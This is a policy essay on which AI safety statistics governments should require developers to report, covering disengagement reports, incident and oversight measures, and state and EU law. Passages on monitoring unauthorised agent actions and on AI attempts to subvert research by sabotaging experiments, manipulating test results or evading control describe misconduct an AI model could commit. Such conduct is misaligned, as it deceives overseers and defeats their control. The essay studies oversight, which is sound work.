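Many of these objections are weaker if a developer reports to the government instead of the public. Kolt and colleagues, some of whom worked at Google DeepMind, propose such a system, in which the public would receive none of the reports. Details of how a developer builds its models would go only to the government. Information about test results, incidents and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers that contributed reports of their own. Reports to these experts and developers could omit the reporting developer's name, but the government would see it.

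Confidential filing with a regulator is better for transcripts, test questions and descriptions of near misses, which a developer couldn't safely publish. The regulator can also ask follow-up questions and order further tests.

But the arrangement works only if the regulator is good at its job. Kolt and colleagues say the recipient needs secure systems, technical skill, the legal power to act and independence, and they call this combination a "muscle" that governments have yet to develop. They also note that early drafts of the EU's AI Act left out general-purpose models. If a regulator misread or ignored an alarming figure, no one outside could object. The people who criticized Anthropic's poll and its 40-fold estimate would have had no access to a confidential file.

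Customers and investors would lose out too, because they couldn't compare companies. They also couldn't treat a missing figure as a warning, since they wouldn't know whether the developer had filed it.

Toner and colleagues mention a two-tier arrangement in which government receives detailed, sensitive information and the public receives more general reports. This seems the best answer for summary metrics in particular. An aggregate statistic leaves out most of what makes the underlying logs dangerous or commercially valuable, so there is usually less reason to keep it secret. The public number is also more trustworthy because the regulator can recalculate it from the confidential filing. There would still be exceptions, such as safeguard failure rates, and it is reasonable to ask the developer to justify each one to the regulator. In the United States, constitutional limits on compelled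 speech may also affect which figures a government can force a company to publish.

### California's disengagement reports

California has tried compulsory publication of a safety statistic in another part of the AI industry. Under rules that took effect in 2014, companies testing self-driving cars on the state's public roads had to report each year how many miles the cars had driven themselves and how often they "disengaged". The state's Department of Motor Vehicles published the reports, and journalists divided the miles by the disengagements to rank the companies.

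A disengagement meant that the self-driving mode switched off because the technology had failed or because the test driver had to take over immediately for safety. Under this definition, each company decided when safety had required a takeover. Google said in its first report that its cars left self-driving mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It reported 341 disengagements in about 424,000 miles, and used a simulator to judge what the car would have done if the driver had not stepped in.

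Apple changed its definition of a disengagement partway through 2018. Its report for that year listed 69,510 disengagements in 79,745 miles, but from July it counted only "important disengagements", which might have led to a safety problem or a traffic violation. There were 28 of those in 56,135 miles. The rate fell from one disengagement every third of a mile before the change to one every 2,005 miles after it, and almost none of that difference can have come from better driving. Apple disclosed the new definition, so careful readers could see that the two periods weren't comparable, but rankings that used the figure for the whole year put Apple at or near the bottom.

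The 2019 reports made the ranking look even less reliable. Baidu, a Chinese company, reported 6 disengagements in 108,300 miles, or one every 18,050 miles. Waymo, Google's former self-driving project, reported 110 in 1.45 million miles, or one every 13,200. Baidu appeared to have overtaken Waymo, which many people considered the leader. But with only 6 events, Baidu's true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 8,000 to 49,000 miles. The companies also drove on different roads, and a car's performance on quiet suburban streets doesn't show how well it would handle central San Francisco.

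Tesla reported no self-driving miles in several years because it classed the system in its customers' cars as driver assistance, which the rule didn't cover. The rule also applied only to testing, not commercial service, so the statistic covered less of the industry's driving as companies began carrying paying passengers.

The measure also created poor incentives, because a company could improve its figure by choosing easy routes or by telling its drivers to wait longer before taking over. Waiting longer would have made testing more dangerous. Waymo and its competitor Cruise publicly criticised the measure, and Kyle Vogt, a founder of Cruise, said it was a myth that the measure showed readiness for commercial service.

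California's experience is a strong argument against requiring a statistic that companies define for themselves and that ignores how hard the work was. A compulsory rate of unauthorised actions by AI agents could fail in the same way, because developers would have to decide what counts as unauthorised and their customers would give the agents very different jobs. California's experience is a weaker argument against publication itself, because the companies also had to describe individual disengagements, and these public descriptions helped outsiders work out that the totals were not comparable. If the companies had filed the reports in confidence, the department might have gone on relying on the totals unchallenged.

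In 2025 the department proposed replacing the disengagement reports with reports on more specific events, including system failures, hard braking and cars that stop and block traffic. Since 2021 the federal road safety regulator has also required companies to report crashes involving automated vehicles. Crashes are easier to define than disengagements and matter more to the public, but the federal order doesn't require companies to report how many miles their cars have driven. Outsiders can calculate a crash rate only for companies that choose to publish their mileage, as Waymo does.

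## Which statistics could be required

California required public reporting of the disengagement rate, but the statistic still misled people. Lawmakers who want to do better with AI need a way to judge a statistic before requiring it.

### Five criteria

A required statistic should inform a decision. There is little reason to collect one unless a regulator, a customer or the developer's own board can say what they would do differently if the number doubled.

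An auditor should be able to recalculate a required statistic from records, for instance by counting actions in session logs. Anthropic's poll on productivity is harder to check, because an auditor could confirm how many people answered but not whether their answers were right.

The number should also be hard to game. Ideally, the easiest way for a developer to improve it is to improve whatever it measures. The disengagement rate was very easy to game, because a company could improve it by choosing easier roads.

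A required statistic should have a definition that can stay the same for years, because readers need several comparable values to see a trend. It should also reveal little that would help an attacker or a competitor.

Few statistics meet all five criteria, but some failures matter more than others. If a number is too sensitive to publish, the developer can file it confidentially with a regulator. If a benchmark will soon saturate, the regulator can plan to replace it. A number that is easy to game or impossible to audit is a worse choice, because neither the public nor the regulator can rely on it.

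### Test results

Developers already publish many test scores, so a rule could start by specifying what must accompany them. STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests proposed by McCaslin and colleagues, does this with 28 criteria in six groups. These are the main ones:

| Part of the report | What the developer must state |
|---|---|
| Relevance to a threat | The capability and threat in question, the scores that would show the capability is present or absent, and a sample question |
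| Construction and grading | The number and format of the questions, the origin of the grading criteria, and how far graders agree |
| Running the model | The exact version, the safeguards switched on, and the methods for drawing out its best performance |
| Results | Typical or best scores, the number of runs, the uncertainty, and results under other conditions |
| Comparison with people | Who they were, how the developer recruited them and how they scored, or why there is no such comparison |
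| Interpretation | The overall conclusion, what would have disproved it, forecasts for the near future, the time allowed for review before release, and any notable disagreements |

The first group is the most useful for connecting a score with a decision. McCaslin and colleagues give the example of a laboratory troubleshooting test on which science undergraduates score 60%. To help readers interpret its model's result, a developer could declare in advance that a score below 60% would be strong evidence that the model lacked expert-level skill, while a higher score would be only minor evidence of that skill and a reason to run more tests.

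The standard is also fairly easy to check. Assessors award one point, half a point or nothing for each criterion. Five people tested a late draft on two recent model reports, and the team then clarified the wording. All the information has to be in one document, so a developer gets no credit for a human comparison that appears only in a separate paper.

But STREAM covers only how tests are reported. A report can comply even if its tests are badly flawed, as McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge. Requiring developers by law to follow the standard would therefore achieve little unless the law also required them to test for particular dangers. The current version applies only to chemical and biological benchmarks, though the team thinks extending it to cyberattacks or AI self-improvement would be fairly straightforward.

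Evaluation Cards, from Reuel and colleagues, apply a similar idea to benchmarks in general, with a standard record of how each result was produced. Almost all the published results the researchers examined omitted at least one basic setting, so requiring even a short list of details would be an improvement. This would add little work, because developers already have to choose those settings to run the test.

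A law that requires developers to report the number of questions, the number of runs and the harness for every published safety score would also outlast one that lists named benchmarks, because it can stay the same when the benchmarks change.

In a 2025 position paper, Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI, a nonprofit that researches AI safety, argued that developers should also report test results both with and without safeguards, because either figure can mislead on its own. Suppose a model usefully answers 40% of a set of hazardous questions with its safeguards off and 2% with them on, and its successor answers 70% and 2% (invented figures). If the developer publishes only the results with safeguards on, the two models will appear equally safe, but anyone who defeats the new model's safeguards will get much more help than before.

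Publishing only the figure without safeguards would mislead in the other direction, by making a well-protected model look as dangerous as an unprotected one. Bowen and colleagues recommended requiring developers to disclose both figures to approved government bodies, with minimum standards for what the public sees. Limiting full disclosure to those bodies would keep a ranking of safeguard failures away from attackers.

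Test scores can therefore do well on the first two criteria, but developers can still game them by making only a half-hearted attempt to draw out the model's abilities. STREAM's requirement to describe those attempts makes this easier to spot, though readers would still need to know what a serious attempt looks like.

### Incidents and human review

Operational statistics don't depend on a benchmark, so developers can report the same ones for longer. Their main weakness is usually the denominator. MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026) reports that Anthropic's AI agents submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August 2026. Twenty would be alarming in a few hundred sessions and much less so in several million. The problem needs fixing in either case, but the count alone can't show whether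 agents are becoming more or less reliable.

Jay Clayton, who heads President Trump's new task force on AI, cited the visa applications to explain why the task force was considering compulsory incident reports. If the government collects incident reports but not the number of sessions, the data will have the same gap as the federal crash reports for self-driving cars, which lack mileage.

Even a rate with a good denominator depends on what share of incidents the developer detects. Suppose agents attempt 10 unauthorised actions per 1,000 sessions in each of two successive quarters. If monitoring catches 40% of them in the first quarter and 70% in the second, the recorded rate rises from 4 to 7 per 1,000, although the agents behaved no worse. A developer would therefore look worse if it improved its monitoring, and could report a rate of zero if it stopped monitoring altogether.

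*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers mostly at GovAI, an AI policy institute, proposes two measures that could correct for this. The first is a count of incidents in which AI systems try to subvert a company's research, for example by sabotaging an experiment or manipulating test results. The second is the share of such attempts that monitoring catches when staff tell a model to make them. Dividing the recorded rate by the share caught gives an estimate of the true rate, which is 10 in both quarters of the example. The estimate is rough because a model that follows orders to misbehave may be easier or harder to catch than one that misbehaves unprompted.

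Chan and colleagues propose that the company record each incident's task, the model involved, the model's degree of autonomy, how severe the incident was, and how it was detected. The company would also assess whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or had just misunderstood its instructions. An auditor could use these records to check whether the company had classified borderline cases consistently.

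One measure of oversight is the share of AI output that a person examines, which appears in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. If staff can examine 1,000 pieces of AI work a day and the AI produces 2,000, the share is 50%. If output grows to 10,000 and staff still examine 1,000, the share falls to 10%. A regulator could see from this trend that a company was losing track of its own research before anything had gone wrong.

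A developer could keep the share high by asking people to glance at everything. Someone with 480 items to approve in an eight-hour day has one minute for each. Americans for Responsible Innovation would therefore pair the share with a test of whether the oversight is meaningful. The test would cover whether people can intervene before the AI's output enters the wider research process, and whether the volume and speed leave time for proper assessment. It would also cover whether supervisors have the information and resources to verify safety, and whether review procedures keep people in control of the decisions AI systems make.

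Chan and colleagues propose a more direct check. A company would take random samples of AI-produced code, analyses and training logs, record what kind of review each item had received, and count the defects found later. If items that people had reviewed were as faulty as the rest, the review was probably achieving little. The comparison could mislead, though, because staff may send the riskiest work for the closest review. Chan and colleagues also warn that companies may define defects and reviews differently, so the check is better for tracking one company over time than for ranking several.

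### The automation of AI research

The GovAI paper contains 14 measures in all, because Chan and colleagues think no single number can track how far AI has taken over AI research. They rate how practical most of the measures are and how sensitive the results would be:

| Measure | Practicality | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Scores on AI research tests | High | Low |
| Staff surveys on productivity | High | Low |
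| How researchers spend their time | Moderate | Low to moderate |
| Number and performance of researchers | Moderate to high | Moderate to high |
| Defects by level of human review | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Attempts by AI to subvert research | Low to moderate | Moderate to high |
| Use of AI in high-stakes decisions | Low to moderate | High |

The easiest measures for companies to publish are test scores and staff opinions, which provide little evidence of whether people are still in control. The measures that bear most directly on control are harder to collect and more embarrassing to publish, so if disclosure is voluntary, companies will tend to publish the less useful measures.

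Some of the measures are also hard to interpret. A falling number of researchers could be a sign of automation, but Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable until automation is nearly complete, so the number might stay high or rise. They therefore recommend reading the measures together. If a company let AI make more of its important decisions while the number of defects was rising, that would be more worrying than either change alone.

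Chan and colleagues recommend that governments develop confidential reporting, possibly publishing only industry-wide figures. They suggest four measures for such reporting: AI's role in high-stakes decisions, attempts at subversion, the division of computing power between activities, and the share of research spending that goes to computing.

In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, argued that AI companies should publish how their use of computing power and human staff is changing, how often people review or intervene in each type of AI task, and how far their internal models are ahead of those on sale. It considers the commercial and geopolitical risks manageable, and argues that the public interest in each company's automation of research outweighs the commercial sensitivity.

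Yet IFP advises against requiring companies to publish these metrics. It would limit legal requirements to risk management, incident reports, whistleblower protection and the documents that set out how a model should behave. It relies on employees to press their companies to publish the metrics and on industry bodies to make publication the norm.

Voluntary publication is hard to reconcile with IFP's own requirement that policy should not put more cautious companies at a disadvantage, because it favours companies that stay silent. The risk of writing the wrong metrics into law is a good reason to keep the list of required statistics short and easy to change, but a weaker reason to have no list.

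In a blueprint released on August 10, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) proposes compulsory but mostly confidential reporting on research automation. The requirement would apply to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using at least 10²⁶ calculations and have spent at least $100 million on training AI models in the past year.

Each developer would file a quarterly report. The main figures would be ones an auditor could check, such as the share of computing power that goes to autonomous AI work in each of four categories of research activity. Developers could supplement these with their own estimates, such as how many hours of a researcher's time the AI's work was worth. The report would also include the share of AI output that people had examined. Congress would write the broad categories into law and leave the measurement rules to a regulator, so that the system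 could keep working when companies change how they build AI.

If automation changed materially between two quarterly reports, the developer would have to file another within four business days. That report would give the size of the gain and any safeguards the change had triggered under the developer's safety framework. The blueprint adapts this requirement from American securities law. According to CNA's *Explainer-Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*, listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if they determine it is material to investors.

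The blueprint starts the four-day deadline at the discovery of a material change in one place and at the change itself in another. The difference matters because automation may increase gradually over weeks, and a company could put off "discovering" it. The blueprint also doesn't specify how large a change must be to count as material. A regulator could set a threshold, such as a 10-percentage-point rise in the share of computing power that goes to autonomous work.

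The filings would stay confidential, and trade secrets in them would be exempt from freedom-of-information requests. Developers would publish summaries only for the category covering safety, evaluation and oversight, which Americans for Responsible Innovation considers less commercially sensitive and more useful to the public. The blueprint includes penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records. It protects developers that correct honest mistakes and would not penalize any developer just for reporting something true.

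The government would combine the filings in a report on automation across the industry. The blueprint calls this report "annual" in one place and "periodic" in another. An annual report could be too slow, since developers would file every quarter.

An industry average could also hide a company that is far ahead of the others. If AI did 80% of the research work at one company and 10% at each of four others, the average would be only 24%. And if the law covered only two companies, each could use the average and its own figure to calculate its competitor's. The government could reduce both problems by publishing how many companies had passed a fixed level, such as 50%, without naming them.

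DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Defense One* on October 26 that the group's proposed framework would let Washington see more of AI's role in developing new models. He linked it to Clayton's task force, which Trump created on October 4. According to MeriTalk, the task force has 120 days to make its recommendations, so they are due around the beginning of February 2027. Clayton described incident reporting as a central priority, so incident reports may become compulsory sooner than figures on automation.

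### Three statistics compared

#### Code written by AI

The best-known measure of automation is the share of a company's code that AI writes. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's main codebase in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. Google's figure is 50% of new code, according to a 2026 Alphabet document cited by Chan and colleagues.

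These figures don't show that Anthropic is further ahead. Google's figure is at least two months older, and "new" code may not mean the same as "merged" code. The companies may also differ in how they count a line that AI drafted and an engineer rewrote.

Similar questions arose over an earlier claim. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months, and said that October that this had come true inside Anthropic. Sceptics doubted it, partly because the share depends on whether one counts throwaway scripts as well as merged code, and the whole company or only the teams that use Claude most. The later figure of "more than 80%" doesn't settle the dispute. It could mean 90%, but if it means 82%, the October claim was probably wrong or based on a different count.

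Even an exact figure would be a poor measure of how much human work AI had replaced. If an engineer writes 1,000 lines a week and AI adds 4,000, the AI share is 80%. If the engineer still writes 1,000 lines but AI adds 9,000, the share rises only 10 points, to 90%, although the AI's output has more than doubled. The share is also close to its maximum of 100%, and a company could raise it by having AI write longer code. An auditor could check the share if the company's software labelled AI-written lines, but it is hard to name a decision that depends on it.

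#### Research led by AI

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision. The share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This statistic matters more than lines of code because it bears directly on whether a company has reached its threshold for automated AI research and needs stronger safeguards.

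Anthropic acknowledged that it used its own models to make the ratings. A rating model could overstate AI's role, but mistaking human-led work for AI-led work probably doesn't explain the rise. If the model had made that mistake with 5% of human-led work, the February figure would have been about 5% even if Claude had led nothing. It was under 1%, so such mistakes must have been rare in February.

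This reasoning works only if Anthropic used the same rating model and instructions for both months, on similar work. A newer model might apply "leads" more broadly. To check, Anthropic could rate the February records again with the August method. People outside the company could also rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. If the sample had 400 independent pieces of work, the margin of error on a share of 26% would be about 4 percentage points either way.

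Defining "leads" is harder than estimating any sampling error. One researcher may think Claude led a project because it chose the experiments, while another may think the person who set the goal led it. Developers also have reasons to overstate their AI's role to impress investors or understate it to avoid reaching a safety threshold.

#### Unauthorised actions per 1,000 sessions

The rate of unauthorised actions matters to customers deciding whether to give an agent access to their files, and to regulators deciding whether safeguards work. It also won't saturate as a benchmark does, and it reveals little to an attacker.

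A developer could lower the rate by changing what counts as a "session". If agents make 12 unauthorised attempts in 1,000 four-hour sessions, the rate is 12 per 1,000. If the developer starts a new session every hour, the same 12 attempts are spread over 4,000 sessions and the rate falls to 3 per 1,000. Reporting attempts per hour of agent work alongside the rate would reveal this, because the hourly figure would stay the same.

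Measuring the rate of unauthorised actions requires a written record of what is authorised. Chan and colleagues propose that companies keep lists of what their AI systems may do with different levels of human approval. An auditor could compare each logged action with such a list. But a developer could lower its violation rate by permitting more actions, so it would have to disclose changes to the list along with the rate.

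| Criterion | Code written by AI | Research led by AI | Unauthorised actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bears on a decision | Weak | Strong | Strong |
| An auditor can check it | Good, if software labels the code | Fair, if people rate a sample | Good for recorded actions, poor for missed ones |
| Hard to game | Weak | Fair | Fair, with fixed definitions |
| Can stay stable for years | Weak | Fair | Good |
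| Reveals little | Good | Fair | Good |

The rate of unauthorised actions is the best candidate for compulsory publication, provided that a regulator defines the terms and developers also report how many of these actions their monitoring catches. The share of research led by AI matters at least as much, but "led" is still too vague for comparisons between companies. Developers could begin by filing this figure with a regulator, together with a sample of the underlying ratings, and publish it once several developers could apply the same definition. The share of code written by AI can stay voluntary, since developers already have a strong incentive to advertise it.

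## What AI laws and codes now require

Three American states have passed laws on safety reporting by AI developers, and the European Union has a code of practice that covers many of the same subjects. None of the four texts requires a developer to report its rate of unauthorised actions, the share of its research that AI leads, or any other named statistic, and none expressly requires notice when a developer changes a metric. Some broader duties in these texts can still apply to a metric change, but that depends mostly on what the developer has written in its own safety framework.

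### Who has to report, and from when

California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) came first. It took effect on January 1, 2026, according to National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025), and its text is reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI legislation. The law applies to developers of "frontier models", general-purpose models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Most of the duties that matter for metrics apply only to large developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

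New York and Illinois use the same thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 (WTTW News, *Pritzker Signs Landmark AI Regulation Bill That Aims to Mitigate Risks*, 2026). Starting in January 2027, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a statement of who owns them. Starting in January 2028, they must publish a safety framework and hire an auditor. The Act sets no separate start date for the report due with each new model.

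All three laws are about catastrophic risk, meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a certain kind, such as help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control. The laws therefore mostly don't cover statistics on everyday failures, such as deleted files.

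The EU's AI Act has a threshold ten times lower, at 10²⁵ operations. The code of practice describes one way to comply with the Act, and its safety chapter covers the most advanced models. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a METR guide for AI company staff, lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI among the signatories of that chapter. Meta declined to sign the code and must show in other ways that it complies with the Act. The duties began on August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from August 2, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

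Penalties differ greatly. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation, while New York and Illinois can fine one up to $3 million for a violation after the first. A large developer has revenue above $500 million, so a $1 million fine is less than 0.2% of its revenue. The AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so a developer with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

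### What the public gets

In each of the three states, a developer must publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one. Every frontier developer must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A system card that contains this information is enough.

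The laws don't require a summary of results to include a number, and they set no minimum length. A developer could argue that a single sentence, like Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro, is enough, though a court might find it too short.

The laws are clearer about timing, the subject of the 2025 dispute over Google's "preview". A developer deploys a model when it makes the model available to a third party for use, so a public preview normally counts as deployment. Access does not count if its primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. A company could claim this exception for a preview, but the claim would be weak if the company was also selling access.

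Developers may redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. These rules apply only to information that was in the document to begin with. Suppose a developer has measured how often its safeguards against bioweapons requests fail. Blacking out the rate in a report would show readers that something is missing, but if staff instead write a summary that omits the rate, readers get no notice and can't tell whether the developer ever measured it. In Dye's theory, this uncertainty lets a company with bad results stay silent.

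Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable, "to facilitate verification of model claims". Outsiders could use software to compare results across many reports, and could more easily notice when a developer stops reporting a metric. The law doesn't specify which fields to use, so the benefit will be limited unless developers use the same ones.

### What only regulators get

State regulators receive little about released models beyond what the public sees. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, a large developer must send the state a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models. These summaries are exempt from public-records laws. Within the state system, figures on the automation of research would fit most naturally in these summaries, but no state requires such figures. A developer that made no assessment in a given quarter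 would seem to have nothing to send, even though its framework must describe how it assesses internal use.

The EU's AI Office, which supervises these models, gets much more information. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a developer must normally give the office a model report by the time it puts a model on the market. The report must contain all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks such as help with biological weapons or loss of control. The developer must explain how it ran and scored each test and, where applicable, how the results compare with human scores. It must also attach at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation.

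The report must compare the risks when safeguards are on with the risks when testers have drawn out the model's full abilities. Bowen and colleagues at FAR.AI recommended a similar pair of figures. The developer must also divide most of the risks into measurable tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached.

The code still largely lets developers choose their tests, as long as the methods are state of the art. A signatory must report all relevant results, so it can't drop a bad score after seeing it, but it can decide not to run the same test on its next model. The public also sees far less than the AI Office does, because under Measure 10.2 signatories publish only summarised versions of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risks.

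| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit 2028 | August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
| Test results for the public | Summaries | Summaries | Machine-readable summaries | Summarised report, where necessary |
| Further results for the regulator | Summaries on internal use | Summaries on internal use | Summaries on internal use | All relevant evaluation results |
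| Named statistic | None | None | None | None |
| Notice of a framework change | Material changes, within 30 days | Material changes, within 30 days | Material changes, within 30 days | Every update, with a changelog |
| Separate notice of a metric change | None | None | None | None |

### When a metric change is also a framework change

A large developer in California that makes a "material modification" to its safety framework must publish the new version, with a justification, within 30 days. New York and Illinois have the same rule. A metric change triggers this duty only if it requires the developer to alter the framework.

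xAI, for example, wrote its limit on the MASK dishonesty rate into its 2025 framework. If a company with such a framework replaced MASK with another test, it would be changing a condition for release, and it would struggle to call that immaterial. If it left the text alone and used the new test anyway, it might be breaking its own framework, which is a separate violation in all three states.

But if a framework uses only general wording, such as Anthropic's "dramatic acceleration", the developer can switch to another index or breakpoint without changing the framework's text.

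The same reasoning applies to other kinds of metric change:

| Metric change | Does it trigger the state duty? |
|---|---|
| The developer raises the reliability level in a framework threshold from 50% to 80% | Almost certainly |
| It replaces a test that the framework names | Probably |
| It stops relying on a score that it still reports | Only if the framework gives the score a role |
| Staff apply a stricter reading of the same wording | Unclear |
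| It drops a test that appears only in system cards | No |
| It refits an index with new data | No, unless the framework fixes the method |

The states don't define "material modification", so the less certain answers will depend on regulators and courts.

A developer that names its tests and limits therefore has to explain changes to them and can be fined for ignoring them, while a vaguer rival avoids both. New York partly counters this advantage by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle thresholds and other matters, whereas California requires only a description of how they approach them.

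The 30-day period also weakens the notice, because a developer could reword a threshold on the day it releases a model and publish its reasons four weeks later, after most customers and journalists have formed an opinion. The states also do not require the developer to mark the changes or keep the old version online.

The EU code is stricter about documentation. Every update to a framework, however small, must include a version number, a date and a changelog explaining how and why the text changed. Developers must send the update to the AI Office within five business days. Updated model reports also need a changelog.

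But a changelog records differences between versions of one report. If a developer drops a test between its last report on one model and its first report on the next, the changelog may never show it. The AI Office would have both reports and could notice for itself that the test is missing.

The code requires a signatory to update a model report if it has reason to believe that its justification for accepting the model's risks has been materially weakened, for instance because an evaluation is less valid than it had thought. If a developer had relied on a coding benchmark to show that a model posed little risk, and an audit then found faults like those in SWE-bench Verified, the developer would probably have to revise the report and explain why. This is the closest any of the four texts comes to a duty about metrics, but the full notice would go to the regulator.

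New York and Illinois explicitly require large developers to renew their ownership statements whenever the details change materially, but neither state has a similar rule for safety figures.

### Whether a silent redefinition is illegal

All three states forbid frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Neither ban applies to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances.

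In the earlier invented example, a developer's published rate of unauthorised actions fell from 8 to 6 per 1,000 sessions because it stopped counting attempts that its safeguards blocked. A claim that unauthorised actions had fallen by 25% would be misleading, because attempts and completed actions both rose. So would a chart that joined the two figures with a line. But a state attorney general would have a much weaker case if the developer published only the new figure, with its definition.

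The attorney general would also have to connect the figure with catastrophic risk. That might be possible if the blocked attempts showed a model trying to evade control, or if the developer's framework used the rate as a threshold. It would be difficult if the agents had only deleted users' files.

The good-faith exception would not protect every developer with a plausible reason for changing the metric. A court could find it unreasonable for staff to present the new figure as an improvement if they knew that attempts had risen from 8 to 12, even if they sincerely believed that completed actions were the better measure.

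The ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk covers smaller frontier developers, but the clauses that set the fines mention only large developers. In all three states, only the attorney general can sue for those fines, so a customer or rival who spots a misleading series has to persuade the state to act.

Illinois's annual audit could make such statements easier to catch. The auditor must check whether the developer has substantially complied with the whole section that contains the ban, and may see unredacted versions of the published material. An auditor could therefore compare a headline figure with the records behind it, though the law doesn't expressly require auditors to recalculate it. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and a summary of the findings.

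Federal consumer law covers many more subjects than the state bans. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a general ban on deceptive business practices. Under its 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect their choices. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the company meant to deceive.

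The FTC has long distinguished half-truths from pure omissions, in which a seller is silent about a subject. A developer risks telling a half-truth if it keeps the label "unauthorised actions" but changes which actions count. It runs much less risk of a deception charge if it stops publishing the rate, although readers then lose more information.

The FTC would have a stronger case over an advertisement aimed at business customers than over a figure deep in a system card that few of them read. In a first case under the general ban, it usually obtains an order to stop the practice, and it can seek fines if the company later violates that order. The FTC can therefore use the deception rule to punish a misleading comparison after the fact, but the rule doesn't require developers to announce a change of metric in advance.

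### The statistics that governments must compile

The state laws require officials, rather than developers, to compile some aggregate figures. From January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must send the legislature and the governor an annual report with "anonymized and aggregated information" about critical safety incidents. New York's duty begins a year later, and Illinois's first report is due by January 1, 2029. None of the laws specifies which counts or rates the reports must contain.

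Officials will compile these reports from individual incidents. California gives developers 15 days to report an incident, and New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

The numbers will probably be small, because a critical safety incident usually involves death, injury or large-scale harm. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The 20 incomplete visa applications that Anthropic's agents submitted would probably not qualify.

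Small counts are hard to interpret. Suppose California recorded one incident in the first year and three in the second. The count would have tripled, but if each of the four incidents was equally likely to fall in either year, there would be a five in eight chance of a split at least that uneven. The laws also don't require officials to collect the number of sessions or models, so readers couldn't calculate an incident rate.

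The government's own incident counts could also become hard to compare from year to year. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions of a frontier model and of the developers it covers. If the legislature raised the computing threshold, incidents involving models below the new threshold would drop out of the count, and the law doesn't require anyone to restate earlier figures. The state also counts the incidents its staff have reviewed since the last report, so a backlog could make one year look safer and the next more dangerous.

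The EU code requires signatories to report patterns connected with a serious incident, such as "individual or aggregate data on near misses". The AI Office could receive operational statistics this way, but only after a serious incident.

### Free-speech limits

Compulsory reporting in the United States also has to satisfy the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak. The leading cautionary example is a 2022 California law that required large social media platforms to report twice a year on how they defined and handled content such as hate speech, extremism and disinformation. Platforms also had to provide statistics on the posts flagged in each category.

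The platform X sued, and in *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024) the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the reporting duties about these categories probably violated the First Amendment. The judges found that the reports were not commercial speech and that they forced companies to express views on controversial subjects, so the court applied strict scrutiny, under which a rule survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling state interest. California settled in 2025 and gave up those parts of the law.

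The ruling matters for metrics because it covered counts as well as written explanations. A company can't report how many posts were extremist without taking a position on what extremism is. A requirement to publish the share of AI research that a model "leads" might face a similar objection, since people disagree about what leading means.

A requirement to publish a rate of unauthorised actions should be easier to defend in court if a regulator defines the terms and the developer only has to count logged events. Under *Zauderer*, a 1985 Supreme Court decision, courts are more lenient when a state requires a business to disclose "purely factual and uncontroversial information" about its products or services. Developers could still argue that a system card isn't advertising and that "unauthorised" is a loaded word.

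Laws that require companies to write their own risk assessments may be more vulnerable to First Amendment challenges than laws that require them to report simple counts. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit upheld an order blocking a California requirement that online businesses assess whether their products might expose children to harmful material, even though the state would have kept the assessments confidential. SB 53 also requires companies to describe risks and how they manage them. California could reply that a model's ability to help someone build a weapon is a product safety issue and has little in common with an opinion about acceptable speech.

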